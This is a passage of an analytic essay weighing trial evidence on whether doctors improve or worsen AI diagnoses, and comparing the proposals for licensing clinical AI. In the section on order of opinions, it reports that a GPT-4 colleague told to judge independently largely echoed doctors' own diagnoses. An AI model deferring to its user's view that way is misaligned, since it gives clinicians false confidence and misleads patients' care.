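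Most of the AI in those experiments also predates LLMs. In October 2026, two months after the essay appeared, the same team published an update limited to generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the papers and extract the results, and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves. From 420 papers, they estimate that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for AI alone, so the second estimate uses only a small part of the evidence. It still helps the essay's case, because the older experiments showed the same pattern.

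The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues. In the passage that Medical Economics reproduces, they write that teams of doctors and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of the two. This suggests that the doctor adds nothing, which is a good reason to question the cost of review, but it does not show that the doctor does harm. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which summarises the same review, adds that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, and that teams did better when clinicians weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the work to the other.

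### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose an AI is right in 85 of 100 cases, and a doctor reviews them all. The doctor fixes 40 per cent of the wrong answers, which removes 6 errors, but also overturns 10 per cent of the right ones, which adds 8.5. That leaves 82.5 cases right, so the review made the results worse. If the doctor overturned only 5 per cent of the right answers, the review would add 4.25 errors and leave 86.75 cases right.

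For this AI, the condition for review to help is 15 × c > 85 × w, where c is, as before, the share of errors fixed and w the share of right answers overturned. So c must be more than 85 ÷ 15, or about 5.67, times w. The first doctor's ratio was 4 and the second's was 8. The required ratio climbs steeply as the AI improves:

| AI's accuracy | Ratio a reviewer must exceed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 85% | 5.67 |
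| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

This is the best argument for the essay's premise. Doctors would have to become much more discerning just to remain useful. But the table assumes that the AI's remaining errors get no easier to catch, and they might. If better models stop making reasoning mistakes, more of their remaining errors will come from facts they never had, and a doctor in the room may notice some of those errors.

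Reviewers fail in two well-known ways. Algorithm aversion raises w because the doctor rejects good advice, while automation bias lowers c because the doctor lets bad advice through. A doctor who accepted all the AI's advice would neither correct nor introduce errors, so the result would be exactly as accurate as the AI alone. Automation bias therefore makes review useless, but only wrongly overruling the AI can make the result less accurate than the AI alone. Automation bias can still hurt patients whose doctor would have done better without the AI.

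### Rejecting good advice

According to the JAMA essay, algorithm aversion appears in roughly 75 per cent of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. In the essay's starkest clinical example, as reported by epocrates, GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while doctors using it scored 76 per cent.

Those figures come from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Sánchez (2026) describes the trial in detail in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. Fifty doctors worked through complex vignettes. Half had their usual reference sources, and the other half had GPT-4 as well. Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the answers. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could easily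 be due to chance.

The scores measure the quality of a written answer, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis, rather than the share of patients diagnosed correctly. An LLM can list evidence quickly and completely. Even so, a gap of 16 points is large. Access to the LLM could have raised the doctors' scores considerably, but it barely did.

It is less clear that aversion was the reason. Whatcott writes that the chat logs showed doctors ignoring the model when it disagreed with their first diagnosis. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure the cause, and treats aversion as one of several untested explanations. Another is that the doctors wrote poor prompts. A doctor who asks the model a narrow question never sees the answer it would have given to the whole case, so the doctor cannot have rejected that answer.

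A later trial in Pakistan reduced that problem by first training the doctors to use an LLM. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that those given an LLM then scored 71.4 per cent on average, against 42.6 per cent for those given conventional resources. But the LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it (confidence interval 5.5 to 17.5). Of the trials with doctors, this one gives the essay its clearest support, because the doctors had been trained to use the LLM and still scored lower than it did alone.

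Signs of the problem also appear outside vignettes. Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial fully followed only a fifth of the LLM's red alerts, although a panel of doctors thought nearly all the alerts were sound. The study of online urgent care by Zeltzer and colleagues is harder to interpret because nobody knows whether its doctors had read the AI's advice.

### Accepting bad advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested for the opposite failure, in which doctors follow AI advice that is wrong. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

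Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system blocks signals from nerves to muscles. The recommended diagnosis was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and the recommendation cited an electrical test of her muscles that the doctors had never seen.

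Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After adjustment the gap was 14 points. That is an average over all six cases, so if the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases it concerned, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much the course helped. No group worked without AI, so it is unclear whether flawed advice was worse than none.

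In an American experiment, Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 clinicians vignettes of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time, according to *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model, but fell by 11.3 points when the researchers had deliberately biased the model.

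Some clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps increased the gain from 2.9 to 4.4 points with the accurate model. With the biased model, they did little to reduce the loss, although their purpose was to let clinicians see that something was wrong.

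Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from about 80 to 20 per cent, and that of the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

All these researchers made the AI wrong far more often than any hospital would tolerate, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. The effect may also have little to do with AI, because in another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same bad advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

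Tao and colleagues compared notes from real consultations by Chinese specialists who had received the chatbot's reports with notes by specialists who had not, and could not tell the two apart. This is reassuring because it suggests that the specialists did not copy the chatbot's assessments, but it could also mean that they took little notice of them.

A doctor who trusts AI more overrules fewer of its right answers but also catches fewer of its wrong ones, so urging doctors to trust it more, or less, will not solve both problems. Review improves only if doctors get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or if somebody changes how doctors work with the AI.

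### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a different way for doctors to work with AI. The researchers set up a version of GPT-4 to act as a colleague by giving its own assessment of a case, comparing it with the doctor's, and commenting on where they disagreed. Seventy American doctors took part, and each session was randomly assigned to one of two orders. In one, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, the doctors answered first with their usual resources, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers. The researchers used those first answers as the score for doctors without AI.

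| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors first, AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion, then doctors | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both assisted groups clearly beat conventional resources. AI alone scored highest, but not significantly higher than the assisted groups. The researchers scored only 30 of its answers, so they could have missed a real difference of a few points. (The preprint's abstract gives 90 per cent for AI alone, but its results section gives 87, as does Cohen, in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, a report on the published version.)

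Everett and colleagues used the same vignettes and scoring as Goh and colleagues, and both teams used GPT-4. Doctors using the AI scored 16 points below the AI alone in Goh's earlier trial, but only 2 to 5 points below it in Everett's. The comparison is rough because the doctors were different and the AI scored somewhat lower in the second trial. But unaided doctors scored about the same in both, which suggests that much of the gap in the first trial arose because doctors had to work out for themselves how to use a chatbot. In the second, a facilitator showed everyone how to paste in the whole case.

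The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, with a confidence interval from 1 to 16. One possible reason is that the AI deferred to the doctors when it went second. The researchers had instructed it to assess each case independently, yet when it had seen a doctor's answers, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of cases. When it went first, its list matched one of those doctors' lists that closely in only 3 per cent. A doctor whose own diagnoses come back as a second opinion may feel more certain without having any more reason to be. Designers could fix this by hiding the doctor's answer from the AI until it has finished its own assessment.

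Still, doctors' scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's second opinion, and fell in 12.

Many safety proposals have doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so that its answer cannot sway them. There is little evidence that this helps. Bihorac cites an experiment in which 48 doctors listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve the doctors' overall accuracy.

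### Choosing a treatment

Diagnosis usually has a right answer, but choosing what to do next often does not. Cohen gives the example of a mass in a patient's lung. The doctor could take a biopsy now, order more scans or wait, and the choice depends partly on whether the patient tends to miss appointments and how they feel about invasive procedures.

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a randomised trial of management decisions, with 92 doctors and five vignettes. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2) than those with only conventional resources, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors with only conventional resources, but did no better than the doctors who used it.

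This result does not fully support either side. The AI scored higher than doctors alone. Adding a doctor did not measurably lower the AI's score, so the essay's rule did not hold here, but it did not raise the score either, and a hospital would have to pay for the doctor's time.

A simulation with patient actors would be more realistic than vignettes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared doctors assisted by AI during a simulated consultation with AI alone. It found no significant difference, but the estimate is so imprecise that the assisted doctors' odds of success could have been less than half the AI's or more than three times as high.

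At least one study points the other way. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* summarises Lam and colleagues' study of complex cases, *Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance*, as showing that doctors and leading models did better together than either did alone. The summary also notes that the number of cases was limited.

### Deskilling

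A doctor who stops practising a skill may become a worse reviewer. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly, by Budzyń and colleagues. They examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The centres did not use the AI for every procedure, so the researchers could compare 795 colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after.

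The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of unassisted procedures before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent after. The confidence interval for this 6-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the drop could plausibly be due to a change in the patients. If doctors switched the AI on for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, there would have been fewer to find in the rest. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts.

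Even if the loss is real, it concerns doctors working without AI, and detection improves when they use it. In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 54.8 per cent of patients, against 40.4 per cent without it. The Polish study did not test whether deskilled doctors catch fewer of an AI's mistakes, which is the important question for the essay. Colonoscopy is also outside the essay's five tasks.

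Students might never acquire the skill. Bihorac describes a Chinese experiment in which medical students practised with an AI that gave answers on request, with one that only asked them to explain their reasoning, or with no AI. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, the students attempted one difficult case. The success rate was 24.6 per cent for those who had started with the questioning AI, 14.4 per cent for those who could get answers from the start, and 9 per cent for those with no AI. One case is very little evidence, but the result suggests that the effect on skill depends on the tool's design, and that training without AI is not automatically better.

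Some lost skills may not matter. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted by Tanner, once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Twenty years later, he says, they rarely need to. This would support the essay's case more than the AMA's, because if doctors no longer need to be able to diagnose without AI, it is hard to see what they would contribute by reviewing its work.

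### What chess adds

The history of chess fits the essay's forecast but not the rule behind it. From 2005, when a human last beat a machine unaided, until around 2017, machines were consistently better than humans, but a human and machine together were still better than the machine alone. If medicine followed the same course, AI could surpass doctors at the essay's five tasks by 2030, and hybrid care could remain the best option into the 2040s.

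There is no particular reason to expect the period in which doctor-AI pairs are best to last 12 years. Chess players learn within hours, from the result of the game, whether their judgement was good. The rules of chess never change, and a program can test a move by playing the game forward. A doctor who overrules an AI about a headache may never hear what happened to the patient. These differences probably make doctors worse than chess players at learning when to overrule a machine, which would shorten the period. But a doctor, unlike a chess player, can find out things the AI does not know, which would lengthen it.

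### Whether review has to do harm

A reviewer who overruled the AI only when their own answer was more likely to be right could not lower accuracy in the long run. The losses in the experiments therefore come from people misjudging when they know better than the AI. They made these misjudgments under particular conditions, which can change.

One change is to have the doctor review fewer cases. In the earlier example, the AI is right in 85 of 100 cases, and the doctor makes it worse by fixing 40 per cent of its errors and overturning 10 per cent of its right answers. If the AI can mark 30 cases as uncertain, and those include 12 of its 15 errors, the doctor can review only those 30. The review then removes 4.8 errors and adds 1.8, so 88 cases end up right, compared with 82.5 when the doctor reviews all 100. The same doctor now improves the results because errors are so common among the uncertain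 cases that review helps as long as the share of errors fixed is more than 1.5 times the share of right answers overturned.

This depends on the AI detecting when it is likely to be wrong, which LLMs do imperfectly. There is also little direct evidence: in their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned different parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, the pairs did slightly better than either alone, but the estimate was too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour had significantly better results than those without, but other differences between the experiments could explain this.

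Another change is to let people learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

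People who saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback did worse with the AI than the person or the AI, whichever was better, did alone (g = −0.31). When people had both explanations and feedback, the result was positive (g = 0.30), although its interval includes zero. No experiment assigned feedback at random, so this only suggests that feedback helps. It makes sense, though, that people can't learn which advice to distrust if nobody tells them when it was wrong.

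Berger and colleagues acknowledge that feedback helps less when it is slow or unreliable, as it often is in medicine. But a clinic can provide some feedback itself. Penda did this by coaching its Kenyan clinicians, who then left fewer red alerts unresolved.

The essay's premise is thus a reasonable description of what usually happens when a person sees the output of a better AI and makes the final decision. Many hospitals will probably work this way, and the authors' warning will apply to those that do. But the premise does not necessarily hold for every form of hybrid care. To show that autonomous AI will be the best care in 2030, the authors have to compare it with well-designed review, and the evidence they cite mostly concerns ordinary review.

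### When rare errors are grave

In all these comparisons, every error counts the same. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that where a few errors are extremely harmful, it may be worth keeping people involved to reduce those errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

Suppose the AI that is right 85 per cent of the time sees 1,000 patients and makes 150 errors, 10 of them grave enough to kill or disable someone. A doctor fixes 60 of the errors, including 8 of the grave ones, but adds 85 minor ones. Accuracy falls from 85 to 82.5 per cent, but grave errors fall from 10 to 2. Most patients would prefer to have the doctor's review, even though it lowers accuracy. If 9 of the 85 new errors were grave, grave errors would instead rise from 10 to 11, and review would have made care worse by both measures.

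So the case for keeping a doctor depends on whether doctors are especially good at catching an AI's dangerous mistakes. The little evidence available is discouraging, although defenders of review often assume that doctors are good at this. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. The study was small and included an unusually large number of cancers that the AI had missed, but those are the cases in which a human check matters most. On those cancers, the AI prompts lowered the readers' median detection rate from 71 per cent to 39 per cent.

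Hybrid care also has its best record in radiology. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by radiologists, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI. The readers in the British study may well have missed more of what the AI missed, but the Swedish programme still found more cancers overall. The trial did not test AI alone, so it cannot show whether radiologists and AI together did better than AI would have done by itself.

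## Physician control or a licence for AI

Even if trials eventually show that a doctor's review adds nothing to an AI's accuracy, someone would still have to decide which AI systems may treat patients, and someone would have to answer for any harm they did. The AMA wants a physician to direct any AI used in care. Others, including Emanuel and Wachter, would license AI to practise within limits. The two took opposite sides over the essay but had proposed a licensing system together that spring.

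### What the AMA asks for

The AMA's House of Delegates, the assembly that sets its policy, debated AI at its annual meeting in June. According to *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), one resolution requires the association's leaders to lobby for laws that would put AI tools under the direction of the treating physician and mandate auditable data on their safety and efficacy. It also requires them to study how regulators might license autonomous AI, even though the delegates opposed AI practising on its own.

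The delegates were also concerned about insurers, some of which use AI to help decide whether to pay for a treatment. The AMA opposes letting AI replace a physician's review in these decisions. It wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data and guidelines behind each refusal. It also wants the AI audited regularly, including after any significant change to the model. Physician control is easiest to defend here, because an insurer can save money when its AI wrongly refuses a treatment. A clinic that sells scans has an incentive to recommend too many, so its patients need protection too.

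*The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), the AMA framework that Whyte discussed with Axios in August, gives physicians five lasting responsibilities: preserving patients' trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the use of technology, and preparing future doctors. The last includes keeping enough independent expertise to supervise AI, which is the AMA's answer to deskilling.

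The AMA says it does not aim to preserve every task doctors do today. Doctors would have a central part in deciding which of their responsibilities to keep and which to pass to other staff, patients or technology. In principle they could agree to hand over all five of the essay's tasks. But in the framework the AMA names no task that AI could do alone, and does not say what evidence would justify handing one over.

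The AMA said in a press release that AI can augment physicians "but don't call it doctor", and distinguished a tool that supports care from the practice of medicine. It has also asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, to oversee generative AI according to its risk. This would mean closer scrutiny of software that could do more harm.

However, treating an LLM as a device is awkward. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) says that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow tasks. A tool that reads CT scans does one job, so researchers can measure how often it is wrong. A single LLM can interpret blood tests, set drug doses and advise on diabetes, and nobody can test every use beforehand. An article from Penn LDI reported that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative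 AI model.

The AMA's policy on liability followed on October 29. Muoio's *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (2026) describes it as a more detailed account of how different parties should share responsibility. According to Bihorac's summary in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the AMA would divide liability based on each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for what they design, hospitals for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can "meaningfully exercise".

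### The health secretary's second opinion

On September 29, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a conference in Washington that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, reports that Kennedy based this on the length of medical records. He said a patient's record can run to a thousand pages, while a doctor may have six minutes for the visit.

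Kennedy added that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told him it would now be malpractice to diagnose or prescribe without at least checking AI. Another OpenAI executive, Felipe Millon, made a similar claim at the conference, which OpenAI and Anthropic helped sponsor.

The next day, the AMA issued a joint statement with five specialty societies representing family doctors, paediatricians, obstetricians and gynaecologists, internists, and surgeons. Without naming Kennedy, the six groups said that such claims diminish doctors' expertise and could undermine patients' trust. They wrote that doctors ask questions, consider each patient's circumstances and take responsibility for the care they provide. They also objected to "pitting physicians against technology".

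Kennedy was right that a doctor cannot read a thousand pages during a visit. But an AI that reads them all also reads the mistakes in them, and being better informed does not always make its advice better. His proposal was much milder than the essay's, because a doctor who gets a second opinion from AI still makes the decision. This is a form of hybrid care, which the AMA supports. The dispute was mostly about whether doctors can be trusted to decide without asking AI first.

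The malpractice claim does not fit the usual test in American courts, which is whether a doctor did what a reasonably careful colleague would have done. In an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 physicians that Littrell cites, 81 per cent said they used AI professionally, but that does not mean they checked every diagnosis with it. Littrell also quotes Richard Anderson, who runs a large malpractice insurer and expects AI to become the standard of care eventually, sooner in some places than in others.

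Whyte repeated the AMA's position at the HLTH conference in November. Southwick reports that Whyte welcomed AI that brings together a patient's scattered test results, helps doctors find tumours, estimates risk and takes over paperwork. He objected to AI that tells people at home what they have and how to treat it, because they may act on the advice and harm themselves.

Whyte also admitted that he had not heard of any physician getting more time with patients after their health system adopted AI tools, a benefit that supporters of hybrid care often predict. Employers had given the physicians other tasks instead. If this is typical, the case for hybrid care is weaker, because keeping a doctor involved does not guarantee the human connection that the AMA puts first among a physician's responsibilities.

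### A licence earned like a doctor's

Emanuel and Wachter wrote their licensing proposal with Alon Bergman, Emanuel's colleague at Penn, and JAMA published it on April 29. According to IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), they argue that a shortage of doctors creates urgent demand for AI that can make decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman told Penn LDI that giving AI to existing clinicians cannot close a gap of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of clinicians still limits how many patients they can see.

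This argument does not depend on AI being better than doctors. If a patient in a remote area would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment, an AI that is somewhat worse than a good doctor might be better than waiting. The same argument would be a poor reason to remove doctors from a city hospital that has plenty of them.

Bergman illustrated the proposal with a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. An AI model would first have to pass all three parts of the American medical licensing exam, and any relevant specialist exams, with scores at or above the median for recent human candidates. It would then work under supervision at the clinic, much as a newly qualified doctor does, while clinicians reviewed a set number of its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence for particular tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe by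 itself. It would refer serious cases, and any outside its remit, to a human. The licence would need renewing every year or two.

The exams are the weaker part of this test, because LLMs have done well on medical exam questions for years. In the Oxford study, exam scores were a poor guide to how well people did when using the models. The supervised period would be much more informative, but it would have to be long. If reviewers found no serious errors in 300 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error. The reviewers would also have to recognise the errors, which is harder when the AI is better than they are.

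Another difficulty is that a developer may replace a model several times before its licence expires, whereas a doctor changes little from one year to the next. Regulators would have to decide whether each new version needed to go through licensing again. Requiring this could leave patients with an outdated model, but otherwise the clinic's evidence would be about an AI it no longer used.

Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the health department. It would certify AI systems, collect fees from developers, and set standards that bind the states. Bergman says this needs a statute, because a president cannot override state law by executive order alone. He would leave states to regulate matters such as supervision and insurance coverage, but discourage them from certifying an AI's competence.

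### A licence for a company

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, wants states to license companies to provide care through AI. Its model bill for state legislatures, version 2.0 of *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), is dated August 17, the day most reports give for the JAMA essay. A licence could cover AI that diagnoses, treats and prescribes without a human reviewing each case, but the AI could not prescribe controlled substances, such as opioids.

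A company would start with a provisional licence. After two years, it could get a full licence if its AI performed at least as well as a "reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. A company with clear evidence could apply sooner. During the provisional period, the regulator could limit where the AI was used, how many patients it treated and which conditions it handled, and could require physicians to review its early cases.

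The limits on place and patient numbers would have wide exceptions, including for patients with several chronic conditions and people living in areas short of health workers, provided that the patient consented and a physician vouched for their need. These patients have the most to gain from easier access. But some are much more complicated to treat than the people in most of the studies, so the bill could give an AI difficult cases before it had been shown to handle easy ones.

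The standard of a reasonably prudent provider comes from malpractice law, where it is the minimum a patient can expect. An AI could meet it and still be worse than the average doctor, so a licence would not show that the essay's forecast had come true. The standard also has no official error rate. The regulator would have to define it numerically for each specialty, but nobody has good figures on how often doctors misdiagnose patients.

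The state would have 30 days to check that an application was complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if the company's data collection needed a full ethics review. If the regulator missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence after swearing that it met the minimum requirements. Bihorac mentions the automatic licence but not that it would last at most 90 days, or until the regulator decided. Even so, a small state agency might struggle to assess an AI doctor in three months, and the AI could start treating patients before the assessment was finished.

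The bill also makes it hard to tighten the rules. A rule that materially restricted what licensed AI could do would need six votes from a nine-member board appointed by the governor. Four members would be health professionals, one would represent the public, and four would be experts in fields such as technology, ethics or patient safety. The health professionals and the public member together would be one vote short. The regulator would also have to show substantial evidence of a safety risk and choose the least restrictive remedy.

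The Cicero Institute, arguing for the bill, says that people already use consumer health apps with no oversight and that the real choice is between AI inside the health system and AI outside it. The concern is reasonable, but the bill would do little about it, because most ordinary chatbots would probably stay outside the system. Software that suggests diagnoses directly to patients would not need a licence for preventive, chronic or non-critical conditions. Even for emergencies, it would be exempt if its maker did not offer it as a substitute for a professional's judgement and users could not reasonably rely on it as one.

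Two of the bill's safeguards improve on current practice. Companies could not show advertisements during a consultation. By default, payers would pay based on the AI's results or pay a fixed sum per patient, instead of paying for each service. This would remove much of the incentive to order unnecessary tests, which matters because the AI plans in the Stanford study cost three times as much as the doctors' plans.

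Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed. Most bills fail, so this is weak evidence about the idea's prospects. The Iowa bill would have created a "board of autonomous medical practice". The Cicero Institute published version 2.1 in September. ALEC, which circulates model bills among conservative state legislators, has a nearly identical one called the *Clinical AI Services Act*. Bihorac expects more legislatures to consider AI licensing in 2027.

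Nurses and physicians quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, from the trade union AFT, fear that the bill would weaken patients' protections and damage their relationships with clinicians. These workers have jobs at stake, just as investors on the other side have money at stake. The bill includes a finding that regulation should not protect "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". Bihorac replies that the bill's cap on damages and its voting rule serve the economic interests of AI companies.

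### What the AMA would license

The AMA does not reject licensing altogether. In its governance framework, published on October 13, it uses "licensure" to mean permission to operate an AI system "in a defined clinical capacity", and adds in a footnote that this is not a licence to practise medicine. The three proposals therefore use the same word for different things.

| | AMA | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Cicero Institute |
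|---|---|---|---|
| What gets permission | An AI system, for a defined function | An AI model, for set tasks in a set place | A company that provides care through AI |
| Test | Evidence, then continued good performance | Median exam scores, then supervised practice | Performance of a reasonably prudent human provider |
| Who answers for mistakes | Developer, hospital or physician, depending on control | The clinic or hospital carries much of the responsibility | The company, with a cap on some damages |

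The AMA's position and Bergman's could be similar in practice. Both the AMA and Bergman would limit an AI to defined tasks, require evidence before it is used and keep checking its performance. They differ over whether a physician must direct the AI in each patient's care. In Bergman's rural clinic, an AI might settle a routine case by itself. Under the AMA's June resolution, it would have to work at the direction of the treating physician, and a clinic that has lost its physicians may not have one.

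### Where AI already prescribes

Utah already lets AI prescribe some drugs. Penn LDI describes this as a new law, while a resolution submitted to the AMA describes a pilot project that the company Doctronic runs with the state's AI policy office. The Associated Press, in a report that Bihorac cites, calls it an automated refill programme. Renewing a prescription is a much narrower task than diagnosing a new illness, because a clinician has already chosen the drug. A renewal can still be wrong, for instance if the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last prescription and the usual dose is now too high.

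The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill introduced in Congress, would let FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off, but it has not become law. Bressman and colleagues favour licensing AI, but wrote in 2025 that letting it practise independently "may still be a stretch".

Even supporters expect AI to take on only part of medicine at first. According to Landi (2026), the consultancy McKinsey claimed in autumn 2026 that AI can already perform 16 to 22 per cent of outpatient care in the United States. If this is right, about four-fifths of that care still needs people.

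### The doorman

Wachter's main objection is that the essay overlooks much of a doctor's job. He compares this to the "doorman fallacy", an idea popularised by the advertising executive Rory Sutherland. A hotel decides that its doorman's job is to open the door and replaces him with an automatic door, then finds that he also hailed taxis, recognised returning guests and kept an eye on who came in.

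In *The Most Important Thing AI Can’t Do in Medicine*, Chida (2026) describes a woman who came to a clinic with abdominal pain and constipation when Chida was a medical student. Chida correctly suspected irritable bowel syndrome. Chida's supervisor asked the same questions, but noticed that the woman was looking at the floor. He had known her for years and asked what was worrying her. Her sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer, and the woman feared she had it too. He talked with her for 15 minutes, and she left looking relieved.

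A chatbot that only diagnosed the bowel syndrome would have missed this. But part of what the supervisor learned was the family's history of cancer, which affected the woman's future screening. An AI can ask every patient about family history, and in Google's trial specialists rated AMIE better at this than the doctors. It would be harder for an AI to notice her expression or draw on years of acquaintance. Many patients have no doctor who has known them that long, though, and a nurse might also have noticed her fear.

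Emanuel and Baker-Butler call the analogy wonderful but think it fails, because keeping doormen around "doesn't cause deaths". They compare keeping a doctor in the loop to refusing driverless cars. They write that people driving cars with automatic safety features still kill 70 per cent more people than Waymo's driverless taxis would. They add that doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and that 15 to 35 per cent of older people living outside institutions receive drugs considered inappropriate for their age.

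These figures show that doctors make many mistakes, which Wachter does not deny. They do not show how many mistakes a doctor would add to or remove from an AI's decisions, and experiments on that have had mixed results. No trial has compared deaths under autonomous AI with deaths under doctors, so medicine has no equivalent of the driving figure. Emanuel and Baker-Butler may well be right that keeping a doctor in the loop causes some deaths, but so far this is an inference.

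The two arguments also concern different parts of the doctor's job. Wachter's examples are reasons to keep a person with the patient, while Emanuel and Baker-Butler object to letting that person overrule a more accurate AI. A hospital could keep the doctor without giving them that power. The doctor would talk to the patient, notice the patient's fear, and give the AI any fact it had missed, and the AI would then choose the tests. This would preserve most of what Chida describes without adding the errors that worry Emanuel.

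The arrangement would not always work, because a doctor who senses that a patient is much sicker than the notes suggest may be unable to explain why to the AI. It would also be expensive. A hospital that keeps doctors for their company and conversation has to pay them a doctor's salary, and might decide that someone cheaper could do it. Wachter's analogy is a good reason not to count only the visible task, but it does not settle how many doctors medicine will need. Researchers could test the analogy by measuring whether patients without a doctor skip more treatment, miss more follow-up appointments or feel more alone with their illness.

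### Who owns a treatment decision

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. In an article in Annals of Internal Medicine, described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that clinicians must still be accountable for treatment. However accurate AI becomes, they write, it cannot take over the responsibility of weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and answering for the outcome. Rodman helped grade the emergency cases in the study by Brodeur and colleagues.

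A 70-year-old man with slow-growing prostate cancer might have to choose between surgery and monitoring. Surgery would slightly reduce his chance of dying from the cancer but might leave him incontinent. With monitoring, he has to live with the cancer. An AI might predict the outcomes of both better than any doctor, but the right choice depends on how much he minds each outcome.

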